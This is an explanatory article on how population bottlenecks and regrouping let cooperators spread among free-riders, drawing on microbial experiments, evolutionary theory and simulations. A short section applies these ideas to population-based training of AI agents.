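# Population bottlenecks and cooperation, from bacterial colonies to populations of learning agents

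## Free-riders, small groups and the question for AI training

A population bottleneck is a sharp drop in the number of individuals from which a population, or a group within it, regrows. Microbes go through bottlenecks routinely. A few cells reach fresh food, multiply into millions and scatter, and a few of those start again elsewhere. Under some conditions, this cycle lets individuals that use their own resources to produce a shared benefit spread through a population, even though free-riders, which take the benefit without contributing, do better wherever the two live together. Developers who train AI agents in populations also copy, discard and restart them, which raises the question of whether bottlenecks could make trained agents more cooperative.

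### The public goods problem

A cooperator is an individual or agent that gives up something of its own to produce a benefit its whole group shares. A free-rider takes the benefit without contributing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, such a benefit is hard to sustain when each member's gain depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than its own contribution returns to it, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's.

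In a simple example, four people have 10 coins each and can put any number of them into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among the four. Each coin put in returns half a coin to the person who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 20 coins, and if nobody gives, each keeps 10. If one person keeps their coins while the other three give all of theirs, that person ends with 25 and the others with 15. Each person does better by keeping their coins whatever the others do, even though all four would have twice as much if everyone gave everything than if nobody gave.

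Bacteria arrive at the same result without choosing anything. Many *Pseudomonas* bacteria release pyoverdine, a molecule that binds scarce iron in a form that nearby cells can take up, even if they make no pyoverdine themselves. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, a review of theory and experiments by Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019), explains that when iron is short, a pure culture of producers outgrows a pure culture of non-producers, but in a mixed culture the non-producers grow faster because they don't spend resources making pyoverdine.

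The review also gives the simplest mathematical version. Everyone meets everyone else equally often, and a cooperator hands its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. The share of cooperators, x, then changes at the rate

dx/dt = −c x (1 − x)

The benefit b drops out of the equation because cooperators and free-riders receive it equally often. Only the cost of cooperating separates them, so x falls towards zero however large b is. Real bacteria are more complicated, but the equation suggests that cooperation might survive if individuals did not all mix equally.

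### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Two separate groups start with ten members each. Group A has eight cooperators and group B has two. Both groups grow, but A grows more because it has more cooperators to supply the shared benefit.

| | Start | End | Cooperator share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 | 78 of 100 | 80% → 78% |
| Group B | 2 of 10 | 5 of 30 | 20% → 17% |
| Both together | 10 of 20 | 83 of 130 | 50% → 64% |

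Free-riders gained ground in both groups, and yet cooperators went from half of the total to almost two thirds. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a trend that holds inside every group reverses when someone pools the groups. The plain average of the two percentages did fall, from 50% to about 47%. But the overall share is a weighted average, which Cremer, Melbinger and Frey (2012), in *Growth dynamics and the evolution of cooperation in microbial populations*, use as the starting point of their model:

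x = sum(group size × cooperator share) / sum(group size)

Groups A and B weighed the same at the start, but by the end A, which had most of the cooperators, weighed more than three times as much as B.

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the effect with real bacteria and stated the condition for it with the Price equation, which the theorist George Price published in 1970. For groups that start at equal size, its simplest form is

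⟨w⟩ Δx = cov(w, p) + ⟨w Δp⟩

Here p is a group's starting share of cooperators, Δp the change in that share, w the factor by which the group grows, and Δx the change in the overall share. Angle brackets mean an average over groups. The covariance, cov(w, p), is positive when groups with more cooperators grow more. The last term is the average change inside groups, weighted by growth, and is negative when free-riders gain share within them. The overall share of cooperators rises if the covariance is larger than that loss. In the example, w is 10 for group A and 3 for group B. The covariance is 1.05 and the internal loss is 0.15, which leaves 0.90. Dividing by the average growth factor, 6.5, gives a rise of about 14 percentage points, the same as in the table.

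Researchers disagree about how much the equation explains. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing until someone supplies the growth rates. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The critics' point matters more for the present question, because the equation identifies the two quantities to compare, but only experiments and detailed models can show what makes either of them large.

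### Few founders and limited time apart

The covariance exists only if groups differ in their share of cooperators. If we mix the 130 individuals from the table and split them evenly into two new groups, each group is 64% cooperators. Neither group outgrows the other, free-riders gain in both, and the overall share of cooperators falls. For cooperators to keep gaining, something has to restore this between-group variance in every round.

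Small founding numbers do this by chance. The bottleneck size, n0, is the average number of individuals that found each new group. If exactly two individuals found each group, drawn at random from a population that is half cooperators, a quarter of the groups contain only cooperators, a quarter only free-riders and half one of each. With ten founders, only one group in 1,024 contains only cooperators. If cooperators make up a share x of the population, the standard deviation of their share across new groups is the square root of x(1 − x)/n0. For an evenly split population, this is 35 percentage points with two founders, 16 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

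This is one form of demographic noise, the chance variation in who founds a group, reproduces or dies. Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues explain in the 2019 review that fluctuations in a population's composition shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of individuals, so they are largest just after a bottleneck. How tight the bottleneck has to be depends on how much cooperating harms the cooperator. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* examines an extreme case, in which cooperators die to supply the benefit. As the average number of founders rose, the calculated covariance fell and the loss inside groups grew, until the two were equal at about 1.5 cells per group.

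Biologists describe the same effect of small founding groups through relatedness, which is how much likelier group members are to share a trait than random members of the population. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a costly helping trait can spread when

bR > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the helper and R their relatedness, with b and c both measured in reproduction. For full siblings R is one half, so the help must be worth more than twice its cost. Family is only the commonest source of R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out that the requirement is a correlation between giving help and receiving it, however that correlation comes about.

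A bottleneck creates such a correlation among cells that cannot recognise one another. If n0 unrelated founders multiply at the same rate, two cells picked at random from the grown colony have about a 1/n0 chance of descending from the same founder. R is therefore about 1/n0, which is one half for two founders and one tenth for ten. This is only a rough guide. Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues argue that Hamilton's rule has little power to predict what happens over many rounds, because b, c and R all shift as groups grow and change composition.

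The outcome also depends on the regrouping time, T, which is how long groups stay separate before they merge and new founders start again. A short T means frequent bottlenecks. Suppose the food in each habitat supports at most 100 individuals. Group A has already reached that limit, so if both groups wait, group B will catch up. Cooperators then lose the advantage that A's larger size gave them, while free-riders keep increasing their share of both groups. Chuang and colleagues noted this limit in their own system, where cultures with 20% and 80% producers reach similar sizes if they grow until they stop. A very long T can help cooperators again if some groups lose all their free-riders.

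### Maynard Smith's haystacks

The cycle of forming groups, letting them grow and merging them goes back to an argument about animal populations. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals restrain their own breeding because groups that do so survive better. *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, by the biologist John Maynard Smith (1964), examined how far selection between groups could produce such restraint. He later said, in Web of Stories' *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, that selection between groups can work, provided that the members of each group are genetically alike and the groups differ genetically from one another.

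In the model, mice live in haystacks. One fertilised female colonises each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave and mate, and the females colonise new haystacks. A mouse can carry a gene for docile or aggressive behaviour. Aggressive mice replace docile ones wherever the two share a haystack, but an all-docile haystack produces more mice. The blog post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012) quotes the conditions that Maynard Smith thought necessary. Groups must be isolated for a time, each group must start from one or a few founders, and a group that outgrows its food supply must not immediately take its neighbours' food. The first two conditions concern T and n0, though Maynard Smith did not use those symbols.

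Even with a single mated female per haystack, it was hard for docility to spread. Every haystack ends up with only one of the two genes, so every mouse that leaves carries two copies of the same gene. If a share q of the departing mice are docile and the departing mice mate at random, docile pairs start a share q² of the new haystacks. If an all-docile haystack produces k times as many mice as any other kind, docility spreads only when k is greater than (1 + q)/q. All-docile haystacks must therefore be more than three times as productive as the rest when half of the mice are docile, and more than eleven times as productive when a tenth are. The threshold never drops below two. Taylor and Wilson (1988) describe the 1964 result similarly in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*: unless many mice mated inside their haystack before leaving it, altruism needed a twofold advantage and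 had to be common already.

Many biologists took this as a reason to dismiss selection between groups. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that a single aggressive gene always takes over its haystack completely. David Sloan Wilson, a long-standing defender of group selection, disputes that assumption in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9*. In his illustration, the altruistic gene's share of a group might fall from 25% to 8% after ten generations, and the group would still be 40% more productive than one with no altruistic genes. If the speed of the takeover depends on costs and benefits, altruism can evolve even when it starts out rare. That seems a fair correction, and it means the strength of group selection depends on how fast free-riders win inside groups and how often the groups start afresh.

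Taylor and Wilson calculated that in groups that stay at 20 individuals, relatedness climbs from 0.50 after one generation to 0.77 after 20 and 0.96 after 80, because chance gradually removes all but one founder's version of a gene. In groups that grow exponentially, relatedness stays around 0.55. A long T therefore makes group members more alike only while the group remains small. These figures assume that selection is too weak to interfere.

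Maynard Smith introduced the term "kin selection" to distinguish Hamilton's idea from group selection, and biologists spent decades arguing over which explains altruism. Gardner considers that argument largely settled, because the two approaches divide the same covariance between trait and fitness in different ways.

### Populations that learn

Free-riding already occurs among AI agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) placed language models in a public goods game in which they could also pay to reward or punish one another. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 series, struggled to cooperate.

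Some training methods already contain most of the parts of a bottleneck. Population-based training (PBT) trains many agents at once and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes this replacement as happening after a set number of training steps. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) adds restarts, which shrink a network's learned weights and mix in random ones. A developer could go further by dividing the agents into teams, filling each team with copies of one or two agents, training the teams separately and then pooling them. The developer would need to score the agents carefully, because a free-rider in a mixed team outscores its teammates, and a program that copies the highest individual scorers will spread free-riding.

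A deeper difference is that learning agents also change between copyings. Bacteria inherit the ability to make pyoverdine, and a colony of only producers stays that way until a mutant or a migrant appears. A learning agent keeps revising its policy, the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. If free-riding earns more reward, every member of an all-cooperator team can learn to do it without any agent being copied or deleted. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models PBT this way, as continuous learning interrupted by jumps in which the program resamples agents from among the fittest. In Gardner's terms, the jumps are selection, and the learning is part of "transmission", which covers every change that unequal reproduction does not cause. Transmission has little effect among bacteria over a few rounds, but it could outweigh selection among learning agents.

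It need not work against cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that selfish learners with different learning rates can learn to cooperate in a repeated game, whereas a population that only imitates successful strategies in the same game cycles endlessly between cooperation and defection.

For trained agents, n0 is the average number of agents whose copies fill each new team, and T is the amount of training between regroupings. With n0 = 1, every team starts uniform, like a colony grown from a single cell, but may not stay uniform for long. A short T gives agents less time to learn to free-ride, but it also gives cooperative teams less time to pull ahead of the others.

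## Bacteria regrouped from two or three cells

Two bacterial strains can each keep the same behaviour throughout an experiment, so researchers can study bottlenecks without the complication of learning. Chuang and colleagues engineered such a pair from *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. They avoided natural strains partly because these may have evolved defences against free-riders, which would make it hard to tell how much of the cooperators' success came from the group structure.

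### A shared molecule that switches on resistance

The shared benefit was a small signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes. The researchers engineered the cells so that this molecule switched on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Cooperators made the molecule all the time, along with a fluorescent protein that let the researchers count them. Free-riders made neither, but they had the same resistance gene and could switch it on with molecules from cooperators. The strains were otherwise genetically identical.

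Control cultures confirmed that the molecule worked as a shared benefit. In medium containing the antibiotic, pure cultures of free-riders grew more slowly than pure cultures of cooperators. Adding a synthetic version of the molecule, or cell-free liquid from a cooperator culture, made the free-riders grow faster. Cooperators grew better at higher densities, but this effect disappeared when they had plenty of the synthetic molecule.

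The researchers then prepared cultures in 12 proportions, from no cooperators to all cooperators. They grew the cultures without the antibiotic, diluted each one a hundredfold into medium containing it, and waited 12 to 13 hours. Over 21 trials, free-riders outgrew cooperators in every mixture. Cremer, Melbinger and Frey put the free-riders' growth advantage at a factor of 1.04 to 1.05. Cooperators did not do better when they were rare, which rules out one alternative explanation for their later success.

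The composition of a culture had a much larger effect on its growth. Cultures with more cooperators grew larger (correlation 0.988), and a culture of only cooperators grew about ten times as large as one of only free-riders. When the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures, the overall share of cooperators had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points. They left the all-cooperator culture out of this pool, so the whole gain came from cultures in which the cooperators' share had fallen.

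### Five rounds of regrouping

In those trials the researchers set the proportions by hand. To see whether chance could create enough variation, they diluted an even mixture so heavily that 288 small wells received only a few cells each on average. They estimated the bottleneck size, n0, by counting the wells that received none. At an average of 2.4 cells per well, for example, about 9% of wells should be empty.

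They tried values of n0 from 2.4 to 200. The overall share of cooperators rose after one round only when n0 was small enough to make the wells differ widely.

A longer experiment began with a mixture that the researchers describe as 10% cooperators, and for which Cremer, Melbinger and Frey give the more exact figure of 8.6%. Each round had four steps:

1. The researchers diluted the mixture into 288 wells, with n0 between 2 and 3.
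2. The cells multiplied without the antibiotic.
3. The researchers diluted each culture a hundredfold into medium with the antibiotic, where it grew for about 12 hours.
4. They pooled all the wells, measured the share of cooperators and used the pool to start the next round.

After five rounds, cooperators made up more than 95% of the population. The ratio of cooperators to free-riders nearly tripled each round, on average, even though free-riders grew faster in every mixed well.

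A calculation for the first round shows how such a small minority could get started. If n0 is 2.5 and 8.6% of the cells are cooperators, about 210 of the 288 wells receive only free-riders, 50 receive a mixture, six receive only cooperators and the rest are empty. Because each well has few founders, a single cooperator makes up a large share of its own group. On average, cooperators are 42% of the founders in a founding cooperator's well, counting the cooperator itself, and 5% in a founding free-rider's well. The difference, 0.37, is the relatedness among the founders of a well when each founder counts as a member of its own group. Cooperators thus received far more of the shared molecule than free-riders did, without recognising one another or staying together between rounds.

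Two or three cells could have made very little of the shared molecule, so they would have struggled if the researchers had put them straight into the antibiotic. An initial growth period without the antibiotic turned each founding group into a much larger culture before its members needed the molecule to grow. This let the researchers use a very tight bottleneck without killing the groups.

The timing of the pooling also favoured the cooperators. Cremer, Melbinger and Frey, whose simulation reproduces the five-round rise, point out that the researchers pooled the wells while the bacteria were still growing exponentially. They therefore attribute the rise to the group-growth mechanism, in which groups with more cooperators grow faster and so contribute more cells when all groups are mixed.

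### Where Hamilton's rule fell short

Hamilton's rule, bR > c, should in principle predict when cooperators will spread in such a system, but it is hard to test because researchers can rarely measure or control the benefit b, the cost c and the relatedness R in nature. In *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2010) addressed this problem with their engineered bacteria, in which they could alter the difference in growth between the two strains and the effect of the shared molecule on the cells that received it.

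They found that growth did not rise in proportion to the amount of the molecule, and that this limited how well the rule could predict the outcome. The simple form of the rule treats b as fixed, but if the response is not proportional, the value of one more cooperator depends on how many the group already has.

In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, Matthijs van Veelen (2018) analyses a two-player game that shows how this can reverse a prediction. Each number is the reproductive payoff to the player named on the left.

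| | Partner free-rides | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 2 | 4.9 |
| Cooperator | 1.9 | 3 |

Suppose cooperators are very rare and R is 0.05, so that a cooperator meets another cooperator 5% of the time. An individual that cooperates with a free-rider loses 0.1 and gives its partner 2.9. Hamilton's rule predicts that cooperation will spread, because 2.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, which is more than 0.1. But cooperators receive 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.955 on average, while free-riders, who almost always meet one another, receive 2, so cooperation dies out.

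The prediction fails because a free-rider gains 2.9 from help and another cooperator gains only 1.1. With higher relatedness, more of the help goes to cooperators, who gain less than the measured b. Cooperators that start out rare spread in this game only if R is above about 0.09, nearly three times the rule's threshold.

Some biologists avoid such failures by defining b and c as the slopes of a straight line fitted to the data. Van Veelen shows that this version of the rule always holds, so no experiment can test it. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), he proposes a family of nested rules for different ways in which individuals affect one another's reproduction. To predict the result of a bottleneck experiment, researchers therefore need to know how growth changes as the shared benefit builds up, as well as n0 and the cost of cooperating.

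### A natural shared good and a temporary gain

In *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018) measured such a growth curve for pyoverdine, the iron-binding molecule from the first section. They used *Pseudomonas putida*, a soil bacterium that produces pyoverdine naturally. Wild cells adjust their output to the amount of iron around them, which makes it hard to isolate how much production slows their growth. The researchers therefore engineered a cooperator that produces pyoverdine under all conditions and compared it with a free-rider that cannot produce any.

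Producing pyoverdine slowed growth by 3% to 10%, depending on the culture conditions. When iron was extremely scarce, free-riders could not grow alone, and their growth rate rose almost in proportion to the amount of pyoverdine the researchers added, until it levelled off at about 1 micromolar. Pyoverdine showed no appreciable decay over 48 hours, and cells released it for reuse after taking the iron, so even a culture with few cooperators would eventually have enough.

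The researchers filled 96 wells with mixtures of the two strains. They rolled three dice to choose the share of cooperators in each well, which imitated the variation that small founding groups would produce. Each well actually started with about 10,000 cells, so there was no real bottleneck. Cooperators made up about 33% of the cells overall.

Growth began after about two hours. The overall share of cooperators rose to about 50%, then fell sharply to about 20%. It then stayed between 20% and 30%, below its starting level, for at least 24 hours.

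Becker and colleagues explain the rise and fall with three equations for each well:

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(1 − sx) μ(v)

dx/dt = −s x(1 − x)(1 − n) μ(v)

dv/dt = α n x

Here n is the size of the population as a fraction of the most the well can support, x is the share of cooperators and s is how much making pyoverdine slows growth. The amount of pyoverdine, v, is scaled so that more of it stops helping once v reaches 1, so μ(v) equals v up to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. The second equation resembles the one for a fully mixed population in the first section, except that free-riders gain only while the population in the well is growing. The shares stop changing when n reaches 1.

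At first, wells with many cooperators accumulate pyoverdine sooner and grow faster, which raises the overall share of cooperators. Wells with fewer cooperators reach the same useful concentration later and catch up as the leading wells run out of other resources. The only remaining effect is then the decline in the cooperators' share within each well.

The constant α measures how quickly the benefit levels off. If it is very small, pyoverdine remains scarce for many generations, and wells with more cooperators keep their growth advantage for longer. If it is very large, a few cooperators soon produce enough for the whole well, and all wells grow at the same rate. The researchers fitted α to their data and got 200. With that value, the cooperators' share almost doubled at its peak when the cost was below 10%, and did not rise at all when the cost was above 40%.

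The simulated curves matched the size and timing of the rise in four experiments. They did not reproduce the sharp drop near the end of growth, which the researchers think came from a change in the cells' metabolism. Earlier models had put the peak at the end of exponential growth, but the observed peak came around the middle. The best moment to regroup therefore depends on when the shared benefit stops increasing growth, and regrouping at the end of rapid growth may be too late.

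This suggests that pooling the wells near the peak and repeating the cycle could have preserved the gain, but Becker and colleagues did not test this. They explain that wells founded by a few cells would have contained too few cooperators, and many cells would have died from lack of iron before enough pyoverdine built up. They suggest that a period of growth without iron scarcity might solve this, much as growth without the antibiotic did for *E. coli*.

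### What the experimenters fixed

Both experiments show that cooperators can gain overall while they lose inside groups, but only the *E. coli* experiment shows that repeated bottlenecks can sustain the gain. The researchers controlled much of the life cycle in that experiment, and they mixed the whole population thoroughly after each round. Mixing made the test demanding, because cooperators could not benefit from staying near their relatives. But it also guaranteed that descendants of a successful group could spread to every new well, which may not happen if groups are far apart or migrants have trouble settling.

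The researchers also ended growth in every well at the same time. In nature, a group might disperse when it runs out of food, so fast-growing groups would disperse earlier than slow ones. Neither experiment tested whether cooperators would still gain under those conditions, or whether a strain could evolve to disperse at a time that benefited it.

Chuang and colleagues also fixed the bottleneck size by diluting the pool after each round until two or three cells would found each well, however many cells the round had produced. In a model from *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, free-riding tightens the bottleneck. As free-riders spread, the shared good runs short and the population shrinks. Groups then start from fewer cells, so some by chance contain only cooperators, and those groups restore the population. Always diluting to the same n0 removes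 this feedback.

The strains were also fixed, and in both experiments cooperators kept producing even when their neighbours already had enough. Becker and colleagues' model indicates that cutting production at that point would not have prevented the eventual decline, because all wells with cooperators would still end up with the same concentration of pyoverdine. Over longer periods, however, cooperators can change. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, Raj and Saini (2024) grew a yeast strain that releases sugars into its surroundings alongside one that only consumes them. After about 200 generations, the cooperators had become more common in every parallel culture. They had duplicated parts of their genome, which probably let them keep more of the sugar.

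Free-riders can also change, and cooperators can mutate into new free-riders, as they do in longer bacterial experiments. Five rounds with two chosen strains cannot show whether a population that has reached 95% cooperators would stay at that level.

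## How bottleneck size and timing set the outcome in a simulated life cycle

The *E. coli* experiment ran for five rounds with two or three founders per well. It did not show what would happen with five founders, more time between rounds, or a hundred rounds. The simulation that Cremer and colleagues published in 2012 can vary all of these. Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2015), in *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles*, used a similar simulation to ask whether a single cooperator could establish itself among free-riders.

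In both papers, the effect of the average number of founders (n0) depends on the time between regroupings (T). With an average of five founders, for example, cooperators and free-riders coexist when regrouping is frequent. When it is infrequent, only one type survives, and which one depends on the starting share of cooperators.

### The simulated cycle

Each cycle has three steps:

1. The program founds many groups, between 200 and 50,000 in the published runs, with individuals picked at random from one mixed population. The number of founders varies around the average, n0, according to a Poisson distribution. If n0 is 5, about 3% of groups receive a single founder and another 3% receive ten or more.
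2. The groups grow separately for a time T, while individuals reproduce and die at random.
3. The program mixes all the groups and founds new ones from the mixture. Larger groups supply more of the new founders, which biologists call hard selection.

In the 2015 version, the average rates at which individuals reproduce and die are

birth rate of a free-rider = 1 + py

birth rate of a cooperator = (1 + py)(1 − c)

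death rate of either = n/K

Here y is the share of cooperators in the group and n is the number of individuals in it. The constant p measures how much cooperators speed up the growth of their group, c is the cost of cooperating, and K limits the size of the group. The standard values are p = 10, c = 0.1 and K = 100. One unit of time is how long a small group of free-riders takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

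In a group with 75% cooperators, free-riders reproduce at a rate of 8.5 and cooperators at 7.65. In a group with 25% cooperators, the rates are 3.5 and 3.15. Free-riders reproduce faster than cooperators in both groups, but a cooperator in the more cooperative group reproduces more than twice as fast as a free-rider in the less cooperative group.

Groups stop growing when deaths balance births. A group of only free-riders levels off at about 100 individuals, and a group of only cooperators at 11 × 0.9 × 100 = 990. The 2012 version scales the birth rates slightly differently, so its all-cooperator groups reach 1,100. Cremer and colleagues took this roughly tenfold difference from the *E. coli* experiment. To be cautious, they set cooperators' birth rate 10% below that of free-riders in the same group, about twice the disadvantage estimated from the experiment.

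Many earlier models kept the population at a constant size, but Cremer, Melbinger and Frey (2011), in *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics*, had already modelled size and composition together, because the same births and deaths change both. In the previous section's pyoverdine equations, the shares stopped changing once a well reached its limit, but in this simulation individuals in a full group continue to die and be replaced, so free-riders continue to gain.

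### Why cooperators gain while groups are growing

The group-growth mechanism depends on the more cooperative groups growing faster than the rest. The Price equation gives the strength of this effect at the start of a cycle.

Random founding gives the groups' shares of cooperators a variance of x(1 − x)/n0, where x is the overall share. A group's growth rate rises by p as its share of cooperators goes from zero to one. The covariance between the two is therefore p times the variance, or p x(1 − x)/n0. Inside the groups, cooperators lose share at a rate of about c(1 + px) x(1 − x). The difference between the gain and the loss is

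initial rate of change in x = [−c(1 + px) + p/n0] x(1 − x)

Melbinger and colleagues derive the same expression from the random births and deaths. With p = 10 and c = 0.1, the bracket is zero when x = 10/n0 − 0.1. If n0 is 20, this gives x = 0.4, and putting it back into the bracket gives −0.1 × 5 + 0.5 = 0. Cooperators therefore start to gain if they make up less than 40% of the population and start to lose if they make up more. With 50 founders the dividing line is 10%, and with 100 or more they lose from the start whatever their share. (The supplement to the 2015 paper prints this condition with the inequality sign the wrong way round. Cooperators gain when the cost is below the limit, not above it.)

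This formula gives only the initial rate at which the share of cooperators changes, and a full cycle can end differently. With five founders (n0 = 5), the formula is positive at every share. But when Cremer and colleagues simulated such groups for about three units of time, the share ended higher if it started at 20%, unchanged if it started at 50%, and lower if it started at 80%.

The initial gain fades because the less cooperative groups catch up. The 2015 rates give the following sizes for two groups with five founders each, ignoring chance:

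| Time | Only free-riders | Only cooperators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 980 | 78 |
| 2.5 | 39 | 990 | 25 |
| 5 | 89 | 990 | 11 |
| 20 | 100 | 990 | 9.9 |

The all-cooperator group is nearly full after one unit of time, while the all-free-rider group takes more than five to get that full. Between those times, the cooperative group loses most of its relative advantage.

### Why short cycles lead to coexistence

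The group-growth mechanism helps cooperators most when they are rare. One reason is that the loss inside groups, c(1 + px), rises with the overall share of cooperators. Free-riders reproduce a fixed percentage faster than the cooperators around them, and that percentage is a larger absolute advantage when everyone reproduces quickly, as they do when cooperators are common.

Another reason is that groups differ less in relative size once all of them contain many cooperators. Cremer and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of groups that start at the same size and grow by a factor of 1 + 3y, where y is again the group's share of cooperators. They leave out the free-riders' advantage inside groups to isolate the effect.

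| Cooperators in the two groups | Growth | Overall share |
|---|---|---|
| None and one third | ×1 and ×2 | 16.7% → 22.2% |
| Two thirds and all | ×3 and ×4 | 83.3% → 85.7% |

The groups in each pair differ by the same amount, but cooperators gain more than twice as much when they are rare. When the disadvantage of cooperating is added back, common cooperators can lose overall.

Repeated cycles therefore push the population towards an intermediate share of cooperators. Cooperators gain share when they are rare enough and lose it when they are too common, so neither they nor free-riders can take over. In simulations with n0 = 5 and T = 2.5, populations that started with 10% and 90% cooperators ended with the same share.

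The balance between cooperators and free-riders depends on the bottleneck size, n0, and the cycle length, T. In the simulation with a cycle of about three units of time, a 50% share returned to 50%, so this is the balance for that cycle length. A shorter cycle moves the balance towards cooperators, because free-riders have less time to gain inside groups. If regrouping is frequent enough, free-riders do not gain at any share, and they disappear.

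### Why long cycles create a threshold

The group-fixation mechanism operates when groups stay apart for long enough that almost all of them end up with only one type. Free-riders take over most mixed groups. Groups that started with only cooperators remain that way, and a few mixed groups lose their free-riders by chance while still small. These all-cooperator groups end up about ten times as large as the rest.

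The result of a very long cycle is fairly easy to calculate if we ignore the mixed groups that lose their free-riders by chance. If P is the share of non-empty groups that start with only cooperators, then

P = (e^(n0·x) − 1) / (e^n0 − 1)

new x = 9.9P / (9.9P + 1 − P)

The number 9.9 is the size of a full all-cooperator group divided by the size of a full free-rider group. When cooperators are very rare, P is about n0·x/(e^n0 − 1), and each cycle multiplies their share by

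9.9 × n0 / (e^n0 − 1)

With three founders the ratio is 29.7/19.1, or about 1.56, so rare cooperators increase by more than half in each cycle. With four founders it is 39.6/53.6, or about 0.74, so they decline. The threshold is about 3.6 founders.

This factor is also the average number of new all-cooperator groups that each existing one produces. With four founders per group, an all-cooperator group supplies about 40 of the founders in the next cycle. Each has less than a 2% chance of founding a group alone, and when cooperators are rare, almost all the others share their groups with free-riders. The all-cooperator group therefore produces fewer than one new all-cooperator group on average, despite its larger size.

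Common cooperators do better because a cooperator no longer has to be alone to avoid free-riders. Several cooperators may found a group together. The formula gives the share they need to start with:

| Average founders, n0 | Starting share needed for cooperators to take over |
|---|---|
| 3 | Any |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 6 | 78% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | Free-riders win from any mixture |

The 2012 simulation shows the same pattern. With n0 = 5 and T = 20, cooperators that started at 50% died out and those that started at 60% took over. This fits the formula, which gives a threshold of about 55% when all-cooperator groups grow 11 times as large as the others, as they do in this simulation. Cremer (2011), in *Evolutionary principles promoting cooperation*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier draft of the 2012 paper, points out that the threshold depends on n0 but not on the strength of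 selection inside groups, because even a slight advantage lets free-riders take over nearly all the mixed groups given enough time. The thesis also notes that the formula slightly underestimates how well cooperators do, because it leaves out the mixed groups that they win by chance.

The calculation resembles Maynard Smith's haystack model, where docile mice also had to be common before they could spread. The main difference is that the number of founders here is random. If every group had exactly three founders, a cooperator could never found a group alone, and cooperators would need a starting share of about 40% to spread, rather than growing from almost nothing. Cooperators would face the same obstacle in a training program that filled every team with copies of exactly three agents, even though its average n0 was 3.

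The group-fixation mechanism also requires all-cooperator groups to stay free of free-riders throughout a long cycle. According to Cremer's thesis, it would stop working if mutation or migration often brought free-riders into these groups. The group-growth mechanism tolerates fairly high rates of both, according to preliminary results mentioned in the thesis. This difference matters for populations whose cooperators can change their behaviour.

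### The map of outcomes

Melbinger and colleagues varied n0 and T together and found five possible long-term outcomes. All the settings in the table come from their simulations except the last, which comes from the calculation above.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Cooperators take over from any starting share | n0 = 4, T = 1.5 |
| Cooperators and free-riders coexist | n0 = 6, T = 1.8 |
| They coexist, or cooperators take over if they start above a threshold | n0 = 4, T = 5.5 |
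| Cooperators take over above a threshold and die out below it | n0 = 5, T = 20 |
| Free-riders take over | n0 of 10 or more, very long T |

In the third case, the two mechanisms operate together. The group-growth mechanism keeps cooperators from dying out when they are rare. When they are common enough, they form so many all-cooperator groups that the group-fixation mechanism lets them take over the population. Between those two conditions, the share of cooperators settles at an intermediate level.

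With five founders, lengthening T moves the population through the first four outcomes in order. Cremer and colleagues relate this change to the selection time, which is 1 divided by the strength of selection inside groups, or 10 units with their values. Coexistence occurs when T is shorter than the selection time, and a threshold without coexistence occurs when T is much longer. With three founders or fewer, T matters much less, because cooperators take over whether T is very short or very long.

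Longer cycles therefore remove the protection that rare cooperators have in short cycles, but they also let common cooperators eliminate free-riders. This suggests using short cycles until cooperators are common and then switching to longer ones. With n0 = 5, for example, T could start short enough for cooperators to settle above 60% and then increase to 20. Neither paper tests such a schedule, but it follows from the map as long as n0 stays the same and no new free-riders appear.

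### How well the model fits the bacteria

The simulation reproduces the *E. coli* results without any parameters adjusted to fit them, which is the strongest evidence for it. Cremer and colleagues took the starting share of cooperators, the bottleneck size, the regrouping time and the free-riders' growth advantage from the experiment. They estimated p at 6.6 from growth curves of cultures with different compositions. With those values, the simulated share of cooperators closely followed the measured share over all five rounds.

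But the experiment tested only one region of the map, where founders are so few that both mechanisms end with a population of cooperators. When Cremer and colleagues increased T in the simulation from 12.5 hours to 375, the share of cooperators still rose in much the same way, although the group-fixation mechanism now caused the rise. The good fit therefore supports the rules for founding and growth, but it provides little evidence about whether real bacteria would show coexistence at short T or a threshold at long T. Cremer and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with four to six founders, where changing T should produce clearly different results.

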